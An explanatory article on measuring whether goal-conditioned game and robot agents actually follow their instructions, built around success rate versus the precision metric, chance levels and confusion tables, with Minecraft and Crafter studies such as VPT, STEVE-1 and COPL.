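# Measuring whether a game-playing agent pursues the goal it was given

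## Why a completed goal does not show that the agent followed its instruction

A goal-conditioned agent is a program that acts in a game, a simulation or a robot's body, based on both what it observes and a goal it is given. Researchers build such agents so that one program can do many jobs on request. An agent told to hunt a pig should look for a pig, and the same agent in the same meadow, told to collect wood, should walk past the pig to a tree. Researchers usually grade the agent by counting how often it completes the stated goal. This is easy to do, but it does not show whether stating the goal made any difference.

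### What the success rate counts

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. An ordinary agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of action a when the state of the world is s. Its designers build one objective, such as winning at chess, into the training, so a user who wants something else has to train another agent. A goal-conditioned agent also takes a goal g as an input, and Cai, Wang and colleagues write its policy as π(a | s, g) (*Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, 2023). The goal is often a written instruction, though *Attacca* (2026) describes Minecraft tasks in which the agent gets a picture of its target from a different world.

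Scoring such an agent requires a test for each goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), an early work on agents with many goals, treats a goal as a yes-or-no question about the state: f_g(s) equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g, and 0 otherwise. The agent then plays a number of episodes. An episode is one run, from a reset of the environment to success, failure or a time limit (Cai and colleagues allowed 300 or 600 steps, depending on the landscape). The success rate follows directly:

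success rate for g = (episodes with goal g in which some state has f_g(s) = 1) ÷ (all episodes with goal g)

The goal enters this formula only through the scorer's test. An agent that ignores its instruction, so that π(a | s, g) is the same for every g, can therefore still get a high success rate.

### Games with many goals within reach

Much of the research takes place in Minecraft, a commercial game in which the player sees a three-dimensional world of blocks in first person and can mine, farm, fight, build and craft tools. The game generates a new world at random for each episode, in one of more than twenty types of landscape, or biomes. Minecraft is slow to simulate. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. A Crafter world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, seen from above, and the agent has 17 actions.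 An episode ends when the agent's health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

Crafter has 22 achievements, including collecting a sapling, drinking water, defeating a zombie and making an iron pickaxe. In Hafner's original version, the agent is not given a goal to follow. It earns one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, with small adjustments for health, so it has a single fixed objective. Later researchers added instructions to the game.

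In Crafter and its larger successor Craftax, an agent can satisfy several goals at once or within a few steps. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, turned Craftax into a test with 512 goals and showed a single frame in which the agent satisfies at least three of them by having a stone pickaxe, holding five pieces of wood and standing with a furnace to its right. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, point out that a Crafter agent can place a table, make a wooden pickaxe and make a wooden sword in three consecutive steps. Some goals are also prerequisites of others. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, coal, iron and wood; the furnace requires stone, and stone requires a wooden pickaxe. An agent on its way to a diamond therefore completes half a dozen other goals, whether or not it was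 instructed to pursue them.

In Hafner's results, an agent that picked its actions at random collected a sapling in 50.2% of episodes, placed a plant in 44.6%, collected wood in 24.4% and woke up from sleep in 93.6%. It defeated a zombie in 0.1% and never collected stone. Expert human players did worse than the random agent on two of these achievements, placing a plant in 24.0% of their recorded games and waking up in 73.0%. If the instruction had been "collect a sapling", half of the random agent's episodes would have counted as successes. Such successes are incidental, meaning that the agent achieved the goal for reasons that do not depend on anyone having specified it.

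### How training leaves habits

Agents that have learned something fail to follow instructions in less obvious ways, because training leaves them with prior behaviour, which is what they tend to do regardless of the instruction.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a neural network on recorded play to give more probability to the action the player took next. When the network is also given a goal, training aims to maximise the sum of log π(a | s, g) over the recordings. The network can use any input that helps predict the action. Where nearly all players do the same thing in a given situation, the screen predicts the action well enough, and the network gains little from using the goal.

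The Minecraft model in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) is the standard example. Its developers trained it on about 70,000 hours of online video with no goal input, so it learned what people usually do in the game. They then trained a version further on captioned videos, hoping to steer it with sentences. This partly worked. Across 1,000 five-minute episodes per sentence, the agent collected more logs when given "I'm going to chop wood" than when given other sentences. But when it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the text asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one, which is the step human players tend to take next.

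A reinforcement learning agent learns without recordings, by becoming more likely to repeat actions that earned it a reward. If one routine earns reward under many different instructions, the agent can learn the routine and ignore the instructions. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this risk for agents in CrafText, an instruction-following benchmark built on Crafter.

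Many agents combine the two methods, and then the older habits persist partly by design. When VPT's developers fine-tuned their model with reinforcement learning, they added a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's action probabilities differed from those of the pretrained version. Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain only the four items it could already get, and apparently forgot skills it would have needed later. The developers multiplied the penalty's weight by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 iterations, which left about an eighth of the starting weight at the end. *Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar penalty while training a goal-conditioned agent by imitation. This penalty keeps the agent close to VPT without a goal, a model whose action probabilities do not depend on the instruction.

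Hindsight relabelling makes up for a shortage of examples by labelling a recording afterwards with whatever goal it happened to reach. Most recordings come without a stated goal, and Matthews and colleagues found that even in their training runs, where every attempt had one, most attempts missed it. In their illustration, someone sets out for the supermarket and passes the dentist on the way, so the walk serves as a successful example of "walk to the dentist". *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to write such labels for Crafter. One sample recording consists of walking to a tree, chopping it, placing a table, making a wooden pickaxe, sleeping and waking up. Both "make a wood pickaxe" and "wake up" would be true labels for it.

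A label added in hindsight describes where the behaviour ended, but the behaviour may have had another purpose or reached that result by chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates the role of chance with a small gambling game in which one action always gives one point and two others give random amounts. If a gamble happens to give one point, the recording gets the same label as a safe choice, so an agent that imitates everything under that label learns to gamble, however much data it has.

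In 2023 Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, in *STEVE-1*, used hindsight relabelling to turn VPT into an agent that takes instructions. They report that even with a goal as input it often failed to follow the instruction and fell back on its prior behaviour. Their fix was to compute a score for each possible action twice, with the goal and without it, and to combine the two:

final score = (1 + λ) × score with the goal − λ × score without the goal

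Suppose an agent is told to make a wooden pickaxe. In this invented example, its network scores the stone pickaxe 2.0 and the wooden one 1.5 when given the goal, and 2.5 and 0.5 without it. The final score for each pickaxe is its score with the goal, plus λ times the difference between that score and the one without the goal. At λ = 0 the agent makes the stone pickaxe, because the scores with the goal are unchanged. Raising λ to 1 lowers the stone pickaxe to 1.5 and raises the wooden one to 2.5, so the agent makes the wooden one. Lifshitz and colleagues found that higher values of λ improved performance considerably, which suggests that the goal already influenced the network's scores, but less than its habits did.

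### Four explanations of one success

Suppose an agent is told to "hunt a pig" and it kills a pig. It may have followed the instruction, in which case it would have left the pig alone if told to collect wood. There are at least three other explanations.

An agent may complete a goal because it often does that task even without being told to. Cai and colleagues removed the instruction from their agent's input and tested the agent on the four goals of their Plains benchmark. It still chopped trees in 44% of episodes, and killed a sheep in 24%, a cow in 23% and a pig in 11%. They attribute the preference for trees to trees being more numerous than animals. For that agent, chopping a tree when instructed to is much weaker evidence that it followed the instruction than killing a pig when instructed to.

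An agent that completes its goal may have inferred the task from its surroundings rather than from the instruction. Cai and colleagues trained agents on two tasks, collecting logs and hunting sheep. In one version, both tasks took place on grassy plains. In the other, every sheep hunt began on snowy plains, which look different but have similar terrain. Although the tasks were about equally hard in both versions, the success rate was clearly higher in the second, because the agent could tell from the snow which task it had been given.

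The same is true of robots. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LangForce* (2026) describes such a model trained on images without the instruction. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, averaged over 24 tasks from the simulated RoboCasa benchmark, against 47.8% for a version that received the instruction. The scene and the instruction pointed to the same task, so the second version's successes could have come from either, and the result does not prove that it ignored the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object in it. Three recent models still sent the robot's arm to the location of the scene's original task.

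An agent may also reach its goal by luck. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) watched videos of a Minecraft agent that had to find cows and concluded that most of its successes came from good luck, without any intention to approach the animal. This agent was an imitation-learning baseline that had never trained on cows and got within two blocks of one in 22.4% of episodes. They say the same of an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end, which succeeded in 12.6%. In the appendix, they repeat the remark for the task of killing cows, without naming the agent and right after praising their own method. They must again mean the baseline, because they then credit their own agent with a clear awareness of the task. The baseline killed a cow in 13.3% of episodes, against 40.8% for their agent.

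Li and colleagues give no count of lucky episodes and no rule for recognising one, but their results allow a rough check. A scripted agent that walked straight ahead and occasionally turned, with no way of recognising a cow, reached one in 10.8% of episodes. The reinforcement-learning agent did so in 12.6%, which is hardly better. The imitation baseline succeeded about twice as often as the script, so some of its successes may not have been luck, or it may simply have covered more ground.

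A single success is compatible with all four explanations because they differ in what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Telling them apart requires testing the agent in those circumstances or examining how it behaved on its way to the goal.

| Explanation | Same scene, new instruction | Same instruction, new scene | On the way to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed the instruction | Goes for the newly named target | Still goes for the named target | Passes other targets by |
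| It did what it always does | No change | No change, if its usual target is there | Heads for its usual target |
| It took the task from the scene | No change | Switches to the task usual in that scene | Heads for the target usual there |
| It was lucky | Succeeds as often as before | Succeeds more where targets are common | No steady approach |

An agent can follow some instructions and ignore others. The captioned version of VPT, for example, responded to the word "wood" but ignored "wooden axe". Even on a single goal, some of an agent's successes may result from the instruction, while others would have happened without it.

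### Whether it can, and whether it does so because someone asked

A high success rate shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it does the task because someone asked. For example, Park and colleagues trained a Crafter agent by imitation with no goal input, so there is no way to tell it which task to do. It still achieved a Crafter score, a geometric mean of its success rates on all 22 achievements, of 97.7%, compared with 50.5% for Hafner's human experts.

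Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the same network to take instructions. When given the materials and ten steps to act, the new agent carried out six crafting and building instructions almost every time, far more reliably than the agent without a goal. When it started with nothing, it never made an iron pickaxe on request within 300 steps, and it found a diamond within 500 steps in only 1% of episodes. This is partly because the time limits were much shorter than a full game. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to the training labels, which covered short stretches of play and so taught the agent to reach the next event but not to work through a chain of prerequisites for a distant goal.

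Failures are as ambiguous as successes. *Language2Drive* (2026), on self-driving models that take spoken-style requests, notes that a model may tell two requests apart and still be unable to carry out one of them. VPT's developers could not get their agent to hunt animals by asking, and they observe that hunting is rarer in the early game and much harder than gathering wood or dirt. The number of animals killed does not show whether the agent ignored the request or was bad at hunting.

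## Precision as first defined for Minecraft agents

In 2023, Cai and colleagues graded their Minecraft agents on two measures. One was the success rate. The other, which they called precision, takes account of what else the agent completed during the episode:

precision = completions of the specified goal ÷ completions of all goals

Suppose an agent told to hunt a pig kills one pig, kills two sheep and chops down a tree before time runs out. The episode counts as a success, but its precision is 25%, because only one of the four goals the agent completed was the one it was given. An agent that kills only the pig has the same success rate and a precision of 100%. Cai and colleagues wanted to measure "how well the agent can be aware of the specified goal", since an agent can also succeed by completing whatever goals it comes across.

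### Precision in search and in classification

The term precision comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where it is paired with recall. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, defines precision as the proportion of the cases a system picks out that really are positive, and recall as the proportion of the real positives that it picks out. Suppose a search for "pig" returns ten pages, eight of them about pigs, from a collection with forty pages about pigs. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 20%.

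Cai and colleagues' measure closely matches precision in search if the instruction is the query and the completed goals are the results. Recall would then be the share of pigs in the area that the agent killed, which doesn't matter when one pig is enough. Search researchers often care little about recall for a similar reason. Powers explains that they assume many documents are relevant and that it doesn't matter which of them the user gets.

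The likeness is weaker for classifiers, which sort items into several classes. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, starts from a table of counts called a confusion matrix, with a row for each class the classifier can predict and a column for each true class. Precision for a class is the number of correct predictions divided by the row total, and recall is the same number divided by the column total. An agent fits into such a table if the specified goal takes the place of the true class and the completed goal takes the place of the prediction. Here are invented counts for an agent with two goals:

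| Goal completed | Told to collect wood | Told to hunt a pig |
|---|---|---|
| Collected wood | 90 | 60 |
| Killed a pig | 10 | 40 |

Cai and colleagues' ratio uses only episodes with a given instruction, so it divides by the column total. This gives 90 ÷ 100 = 90% for wood and 40 ÷ 100 = 40% for pigs. In Opitz's terms, this is recall. Classification precision divides by the row total instead, which gives 90 ÷ 150 = 60% for wood and 40 ÷ 50 = 80% for pigs.

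The two ratios rank the goals in opposite order because this agent tends to chop trees whatever it is told. This habit raises its column score for wood but lowers its row score, which includes the 60 times the agent collected wood when it should have been hunting. The row score is more useful for judging whether a particular success is evidence that the agent followed its instruction, because killing a pig is a better sign that the agent was told to do so than collecting wood is.

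Precision also works differently for agents than for classifiers, because a classifier gives every item one label, while an agent may complete several goals in an episode or none. Opitz's recall counts every item of a class, including those the classifier got wrong, but an episode in which the agent completes nothing adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of Cai and colleagues' ratio. If an agent told to kill a pig does so in one episode out of a hundred and otherwise stands still, its precision is 100% and its success rate is 1%. Completions can also depend on each other. In Minecraft a killed sheep drops wool, so an agent told to kill a sheep may also complete "collect wool" by doing so. Powers objects that precision ignores how well a system would do by chance, and the objection applies to agents as much as to search.

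*LLM-BABYBENCH* (Choukrani, Malek and colleagues, 2025) later used "precision" for an unrelated measure of planning. In its test, a language model breaks a mission in a simple grid world into subgoals, and a scripted bot carries them out. The "precision rate" is the share of missions that succeed when the bot follows the model's subgoals and adds none of its own. A needless subgoal does not lower this rate as long as the mission still succeeds. Plans usually fail because they leave out a step, such as opening a door. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a precision rate of 59.9%, but 88.6% of its plans succeeded when the bot could add subgoals of its own.

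### The tasks and the training

Cai and colleagues built three sets of tasks, each in a different type of landscape. The four goals in Plains are to collect oak wood and to kill a sheep, a cow or a pig. Forest has thirteen goals, three to kill the same animals and ten to collect items such as dirt, birch leaves and poppies. Every goal in Flat, a levelled world, is to kill an animal. The paper lists eleven animals for Flat, from chickens to polar bears, but later gives the number of tasks as nine. Episodes last up to 600 steps in Plains and Flat and 300 in Forest. The paper explains these limits by saying that agents need extra time to reach their targets in Plains and Forest, which is inconsistent with the shorter limit in Forest.

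The agents learned to follow instructions by imitating recordings of VPT, which plays without being given a goal. Cai and colleagues let VPT play in each landscape, kept the episodes in which it completed any of the goals, and labelled each recording with the goal it had reached. They restarted the world after each completed goal so that the recordings would be independent of one another.

Their baseline was ordinary behaviour cloning, with a network that processes the image first and then joins the goal to the result. The test with sheep on snowy plains, where the landscape revealed the task, used the same design. Cai and colleagues concluded from that test that simply joining the two inputs is a poor way to learn different behaviour for similar scenes. They discuss only the success rate for this test, but precision would have the same problem. An agent that hunts sheep whenever it sees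 snow, and always starts in snow when told to hunt sheep, will complete few off-target goals even though it ignores the instruction.

Their agent differs from the baseline in two ways. First, the goal enters the network at several layers of image processing, where it strengthens some visual features and weakens others. They call this a goal-sensitive backbone. Second, the network predicts how many steps remain until the agent reaches its goal and uses this prediction to choose actions. During play they subtract a small constant from the prediction, and they suspect that this helps because it pushes the agent towards actions that reach the goal quickly.

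### Where success and precision part ways

Cai and colleagues tested the baseline, each addition on its own, and both together. The scores are averages over the goals in each set.

| Agent | Plains: success / precision | Flat: success / precision | Forest: success / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation baseline | 25% / 23% | 18% / 14% | 15% / 13% |
| With distance prediction | 31% / 22% | 31% / 28% | 18% / 15% |
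| With goal-sensitive backbone | 32% / 43% | 36% / 36% | 19% / 17% |
| With both | 55% / 70% | 57% / 50% | 30% / 29% |

On Plains, the two single additions have almost the same success rate, 31% and 32%, but their precision is 22% and 43%. Success rate alone would not show that the second addition made the agent far more selective and the first apparently did not.

Success rate and precision together give a rough estimate of how many off-target goals each agent completed, if each successful episode contains one completion of the specified goal and precision is a ratio of total counts. In 100 episodes on Plains, the agent with distance prediction alone would complete its specified goal 31 times. If that is 22% of everything it completed, the total is about 141, of which 110 are off-target. The same calculation gives about 84 off-target goals for the baseline, 42 for the agent with only the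 goal-sensitive backbone, and 24 for the full agent. On these assumptions, the agent with distance prediction alone completed more goals than the baseline, both specified and off-target, which fits the idea that the prediction helps an agent finish things quickly.

On Flat, by contrast, distance prediction alone doubled precision from 14% to 28% and raised success by 13 points. The paper does not discuss why it improved precision in one landscape and not the other. The combined effect of the additions on Plains was also much larger than the sum of their separate effects. That sum would have given the full agent a success rate of 38% and a precision of 42%, but it reached 55% and 70%.

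The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Cai and colleagues gave the full agent a recurrent layer, a kind of memory for recent frames, its success rate on Plains rose from 55% to 65% while its precision fell from 70% to 67%. That drop is smaller than the margins of 8 or 9 points they report for these precision scores. They describe adding the layer as an improvement and mention only the success rate.

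### High and low precision without an instruction

Removing the instruction from the full agent's input lowered its success rate on Plains from 55% to 25% and its precision from 70% to 26%. The instruction therefore made a large difference to what the agent did, which could not be inferred from the 70% precision alone.

The baseline received the instruction but did no better than an agent without one, with 25% success and 23% precision. Both agents' precision scores are close to the 25% expected, on average over four goals, when the instruction has no effect. The baseline's success rate alone could have been mistaken for a modest ability to follow instructions in a difficult game.

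However, an average can hide an agent's existing preference for one goal. Even without an instruction, this agent favoured wood over pigs by four to one, so an instruction to collect wood would often have seemed to work. The abundance of trees is one likely cause, and the training recordings could be another. In the hour-long games reported in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the model quickly learned to chop down trees, and it also hunted animals and picked flowers. If that model also collected wood more often than it killed pigs on Plains, the agent would have had more recordings of wood collection to imitate. Cai and colleagues report 215 gigabytes of recordings from Plains but not the number for each goal, so it is hard to separate the two causes.

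An agent can also score high precision without having to choose between instructions. Before the experiments with several goals, Cai and colleagues trained separate agents on Plains to collect logs, hunt cows and hunt sheep. Each agent had only ever had one task, so it cannot have learned to tell one instruction from another. Agents built with the paper's design still scored 83% precision on one task and 75% on the other two, higher than the 70% average of the agent that had to follow four different instructions. Even the simple imitation baseline reached 86% on one task.

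These agents were selective because their training had taught them only one task. Selectivity is useful, and precision measures it correctly, but it is not awareness of a specified goal if that means the agent would do something else when told to. If told to hunt a cow, the log-collecting agent would presumably keep collecting logs, and its precision for cows would be close to zero. To test whether an agent follows instructions, precision must be measured on the same agent with several different instructions, and the score for each goal matters as well as the average.

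### A better score in an unfamiliar landscape

Cai and colleagues' last experiment tested whether an agent can use its skills in a landscape it has never seen. They told an agent trained only on Plains to hunt sheep, cows and pigs on Flat, where there were also wolves, mushroom cows and other animals it had not met in training. They compared it with an agent trained on Flat.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average success | Average precision |
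|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | 63% | 49% |
| Plains | Flat | 58% | 83% |

The agent not trained on Flat succeeded slightly less often than the one that was, but it was much more precise. Under the same assumptions as before, it would complete about 12 off-target goals in 100 episodes, compared with about 66 for the agent trained on Flat. Cai and colleagues take the high precision as a sign that their agent is robust to unfamiliar distractions.

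A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the two agents had learned to kill different sets of animals. The agent trained on Flat had learned to kill wolves, llamas and polar bears because each was one of its goals. The agent trained on Plains had no recordings of anyone attacking such animals, so it may have left wolves alone whatever its instruction, because it had never learned to attack them. Counting only the sheep, cows and pigs that each agent killed when told to kill one of the other two would test this. Both agents had learned to hunt all three, so they would have to use the instruction to spare the wrong ones. The paper gives no such breakdown.

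### What the definition leaves open

The strength of the transfer result as evidence also depends on which completions the denominator includes, which Cai and colleagues do not specify. "All goals" could mean the goals of the task set, the goals that the agent learned in training, or only the three goals in this test. Suppose an agent on Flat, told to hunt a cow, kills a wolf, a chicken and then a cow. Its precision is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, if all the animals on the Flat list count, but 100% if only sheep, cows and pigs count. If Cai and colleagues counted just the goals that each agent had learned, killing a wolf would lower the score of the agent trained on Flat but not the other agent's, and much of the gap between 49% and 83% could come from this difference in counting. Their remark about robustness among distracting animals suggests that killing those animals did count, but they do not say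 so.

It is also unclear whether repeated completions count separately. An agent told to collect wood may gather six logs and kill one pig. Its precision is 6 ÷ 7, or 86%, if every log counts as a completion, and 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, if each goal counts once. Precision also depends on whether the episode continues after the agent achieves the specified goal. If it stops there, only off-target completions before the success are counted, so an agent that kills the right animal first but would then attack other kinds scores 100%.

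The definition refers to "an episode", but the published scores cover many episodes, and there are at least two ways to combine them. Suppose an agent completes only the specified goal in its first episode and four off-target goals in its second. Averaging the two episode scores gives (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%, while pooling the counts gives 1 ÷ 5 = 20%.

Cai and colleagues must have either left out episodes in which the agent completed nothing or pooled the counts across episodes. If they had averaged over all episodes and scored the empty ones as zero, precision could not have exceeded the success rate, because each successful episode would add at most 100% and each failed one would add zero. On Plains, however, the full agent's precision was 70% and its success rate was 55%. They also printed a dash in place of a precision figure for MineAgent, a reinforcement learning agent that succeeded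 in at most 1% of episodes, which fits this conclusion.

It is also unclear how many episodes the scores are based on. Cai and colleagues evaluated each network after every 10,000 training updates, with ten episodes per goal. For what they call the ablation study, they used the network after 500,000 updates and ran 200 episodes per goal. But one ablation result, the 44% success rate for wood without an instruction, has a margin of ±19 points. Sampling error would be about 3.5 points for 200 episodes and about 16 for ten. They do not explain what their margins measure, but this one looks more like the spread between rounds of ten episodes. The gap between 22% and 43% precision on Plains is too large for that much noise to explain, but a gap of one or two points, such as the baseline's 23% against 22% with distance prediction, should be read as no difference.

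## What an agent that ignores its instruction would score on precision

An agent can get a moderate score on precision without using its instruction. The score it would get that way is the chance level. Simple algebra shows that, if a test meets a few conditions, an agent that ignores its instruction averages 1/K over K goals, even if it strongly favors some of them. The agent that Cai and colleagues tested without an instruction came close to this, scoring about one in four over four goals despite its preference for trees.

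### Why lopsided habits average out

Suppose an agent ignores what it is told, and 70% of the goals it completes are wood, 10% sheep, 10% cows and 10% pigs. When testers ask for wood, its precision is 70%. When they ask for sheep, cows or pigs, its precision is 10% for each. Its average across the four goals is (70 + 10 + 10 + 10) ÷ 4 = 25%. Another agent attacks or chops whatever is nearest and completes all four goals equally often. It scores 25% on every goal, so its average is also 25%.

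The general argument takes four steps. Let q_i be the share of the agent's completions that are completions of goal i.

1. The agent ignores its instruction, so q_i is the same whichever goal the testers specify.
2. When they specify goal i, precision is the share of completions that are goal i, which is q_i.
3. If they specify each of the K goals equally often, average precision is (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_K) ÷ K.
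4. If only those K goals count as completions, the shares add up to 1, and the average is 1/K.

A habit can raise expected precision on one goal only by lowering it on others. In a real test, the average will be somewhat above or below 1/K by chance.

### What breaks when a condition fails

If testers specify some goals more often than others, an agent that ignores its instructions will have a higher average precision if it happens to favor the most common goal. Suppose the goal is wood in half of the episodes, and the other half are divided equally among the three animals. The agent that favors wood then averages half of 70% plus half of 10%, or 40%.

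Testers must also use the same kind of scene for every goal. If they place three of the specified animal near the agent to make sure the target is available, but only one of each other animal, then with four kinds of animal, half of those in every scene are targets. An agent that attacks at random scores about 50%, twice the 25% that the formula gives.

Counting goals that are never specified lowers the chance level. If they make up half of what the agent completes, the shares of the four specified goals add up to only one half, and their average falls to 12.5%.

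Stopping an episode on success causes a less obvious problem, because the stopping point then depends on the instruction even if the agent's behaviour does not. Suppose an agent always collects wood, then kills a sheep, a cow and a pig, in that order and once each. If every episode runs to the end, the agent's precision is 25% for each goal. If the episode stops as soon as the agent completes the specified goal, precision is 100% for wood, 50% for the sheep, 33% for the cow and 25% for the pig, an average of 52%. Games in which one goal is a step towards the next come close to this case. Ending the episode after any completion, right or wrong, avoids the problem because it treats all goals alike.

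### Four animals in every scene

Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a Minecraft experiment that nearly meets all of these conditions. A language model extracts the target's name from the instruction, and a vision-language model, which matches images with text, produces a map of where the target probably is on the screen. Their agent, COPL, receives this map instead of the instruction. They trained it with reinforcement learning to hunt cows, sheep, pigs and chickens, and a training episode ended without a reward if it killed the wrong animal.

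Jiang and Lu then told the agent to hunt llamas, horses, spiders and mushroom cows, none of which had been a target in training. In every episode, all four animals started near the agent on the same kind of plain, and the agent carried a diamond sword. Each instruction got 100 episodes, and killing any animal ended the episode. The only visible difference between the instructions' test conditions was the time limit, which was 500 steps for mushroom cows and 800 for the other three animals because they take more hits to kill. Precision was the number of correct kills divided by all kills, so the chance level is 25%.

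They ran the same test on STEVE-1, the instruction-following version of VPT, and on the agent that Cai and colleagues trained on Plains. The COPL figures are averages over four separately trained copies.

| Target | COPL: success / precision | STEVE-1: success / precision | Cai and colleagues' agent: success / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48.8% / 88.8% | 2% / 6.3% | 11% / 36.7% |
| Horse | 49.0% / 89.8% | 3% / 9.4% | 7% / 28.0% |
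| Spider | 54.5% / 96.8% | 73% / 93.6% | 7% / 23.3% |
| Mushroom cow | 40.3% / 97.0% | 4% / 6.8% | 26% / 55.3% |
| Average | 48.1% / 93.1% | 20.5% / 29.0% | 12.8% / 35.8% |

STEVE-1's precision averaged 29.0% across the four animals, only four points above chance. It was under 10% on three of them, but on spiders it was only three points below COPL's, and STEVE-1's success rate was higher. A test that covered only spiders would have made STEVE-1 look like an excellent instruction follower. Jiang and Lu suppose that VPT has a strong tendency to kill certain animals, such as spiders, and that STEVE-1 inherited it. Spiders in Minecraft can also attack the player, which would bring them within reach of the sword whatever the instruction was.

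High precision on one goal is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows its instruction. COPL's average is much stronger evidence, because an agent that ignored its instruction could not score 89% or more on all four animals in the same scenes.

Jiang and Lu present the other two agents as reference points rather than fair competitors, since both learned by imitation from different data. STEVE-1 also had to work through an adapter because its designers built it for a simulator with different controls. In a trial with cows, sheep, pigs and chickens, it never succeeded when told to "hunt" one, so the researchers told it to "kill" them instead. These handicaps may have lowered its success rate, but they don't explain why it would be accurate only about spiders.

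### Sand, dirt and water

The same paper has a second test with a different chance level. In Jiang and Lu's harvest domain, each instruction has one distraction item, and precision counts only the target and that item. The distraction is dirt for "collect sand" and sand for "collect dirt". Both tasks take place by a river with the same shovel, animals and 200-step limit. These two goals form a matched pair, so K is 2 and the chance level is 50%.

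STEVE-1 had a precision of 12.0% for sand and 98.6% for dirt, an average of 55.3%. Most of the 98.6% must come from a habit of digging dirt, because the agent also dug mostly dirt when told to collect sand. COPL scored 70.5% for sand and 95.3% for dirt, an average of 82.9%. It also favored dirt, but the instruction affected what it collected far more than it did for STEVE-1.

The other two harvest tasks have no such partner. For "harvest water", the distraction item is milk, which the agent can get by using its bucket on a cow, and STEVE-1 scored 91.3%. No instruction asked for milk by the river, so the test doesn't show whether STEVE-1 would have filled its bucket with water anyway. The fourth task, shearing a mushroom cow, has wool as its distraction item, and STEVE-1 scored 0%.

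The paper also averages the scores on all four harvest tasks, which gives STEVE-1 50.5%. That average has no fixed chance level. If an agent ignored its instructions, its sand and dirt scores would add up to 100%, but its score on each of the other two tasks could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on its habits. Its average could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

### A table of specified against completed goals

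A precision score shows what share of completions were wrong but not what the agent did instead. A table with a row for each instruction and a column for each completed goal shows both. Jiang and Lu do not publish one for the hunting test, but part of it can be calculated from their figures. Each episode ended at the first kill, so 2 successes in 100 episodes means 2 correct kills. If those are 6.3% of all kills, there were about 32 kills. In the table below, the correct kills and the totals come from this calculation, and the other numbers are invented to show how the table would look if the agent habitually killed spiders.

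| Told to kill | Llamas killed | Horses killed | Spiders killed | Mushroom cows killed | All kills | Episodes without a kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2 | 1 | 28 | 1 | 32 | 68 |
| Horse | 1 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 32 | 68 |
| Spider | 2 | 2 | 73 | 1 | 78 | 22 |
| Mushroom cow | 2 | 3 | 50 | 4 | 59 | 41 |

A habit appears as a column with high numbers in every row. An agent that follows its instructions has high numbers only on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

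The same precision scores could also come from an agent that responds to its instruction but mixes up two animals. If all 30 wrong kills under "llama" were horses and all 29 wrong kills under "horse" were llamas, precision would still be 6.3% and 9.4%. An agent can even use its instruction every time and score exactly at chance. If it always kills a llama when told to, but a spider when told "horse", a mushroom cow when told "spider" and a horse when told "mushroom cow", it scores 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, an average of 25%. A habit would produce an average near 1/K, but such an average does not prove that the agent ignored its instruction.

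STEVE-1's actual totals show that it did not ignore its instruction completely. It killed an animal in 78 of 100 episodes when told to kill a spider, but in only 32 when told to kill a llama. The animal named in the instruction affected how often the agent killed something much more than it affected whether the agent killed the right animal.

Lifshitz and colleagues had made a table of this kind when they introduced STEVE-1. They gave it eleven goals, each in the form of a short video clip, ran ten episodes per goal and watched the recordings to see which of the eleven things it did. Here is part of the result:

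| Goal given | Dug a hole | Got dirt | Got wood | Got seeds | Broke a flower | Swam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get dirt | 100% | 100% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Get wood | 0% | 10% | 100% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Get seeds | 100% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Break a flower | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 70% |

The wood column shows a clear response to the goal, since the agent always got wood when that was its goal and seldom otherwise. When its goal was seeds, it dug a hole every time and got seeds only half the time. Swimming looks more like a habit. The agent swam under nine of the eleven goals and in 48 of the 110 episodes, and when its goal was a flower, it swam far more often than it broke one. The rows do not add up to 100% because the figures are shares of episodes, and one episode can contain several completions. Some of the extra completions are hardly mistakes. An agent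 that digs a hole usually ends up with dirt, so a measure that counts such by-products as errors penalises the agent for following its instruction.

Lifshitz and colleagues describe another mistake, which is not in the table. Given a clip of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 may run to the nearest animal and punch that. In a test with K kinds of animal in equal numbers, such an agent's kills would be spread evenly across the table's columns, and its precision would be near 1/K for each goal.

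Robotics researchers now use similar tables. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated robot arms on instructions such as "put the apple on the tray", with several other objects and containers present. It defines a language following rate, L = S ÷ (S + D), where S is the success rate and D is the share of episodes in which the robot fails the instructed task but completes a different one. This rate is precision with at most one completion counted per episode.

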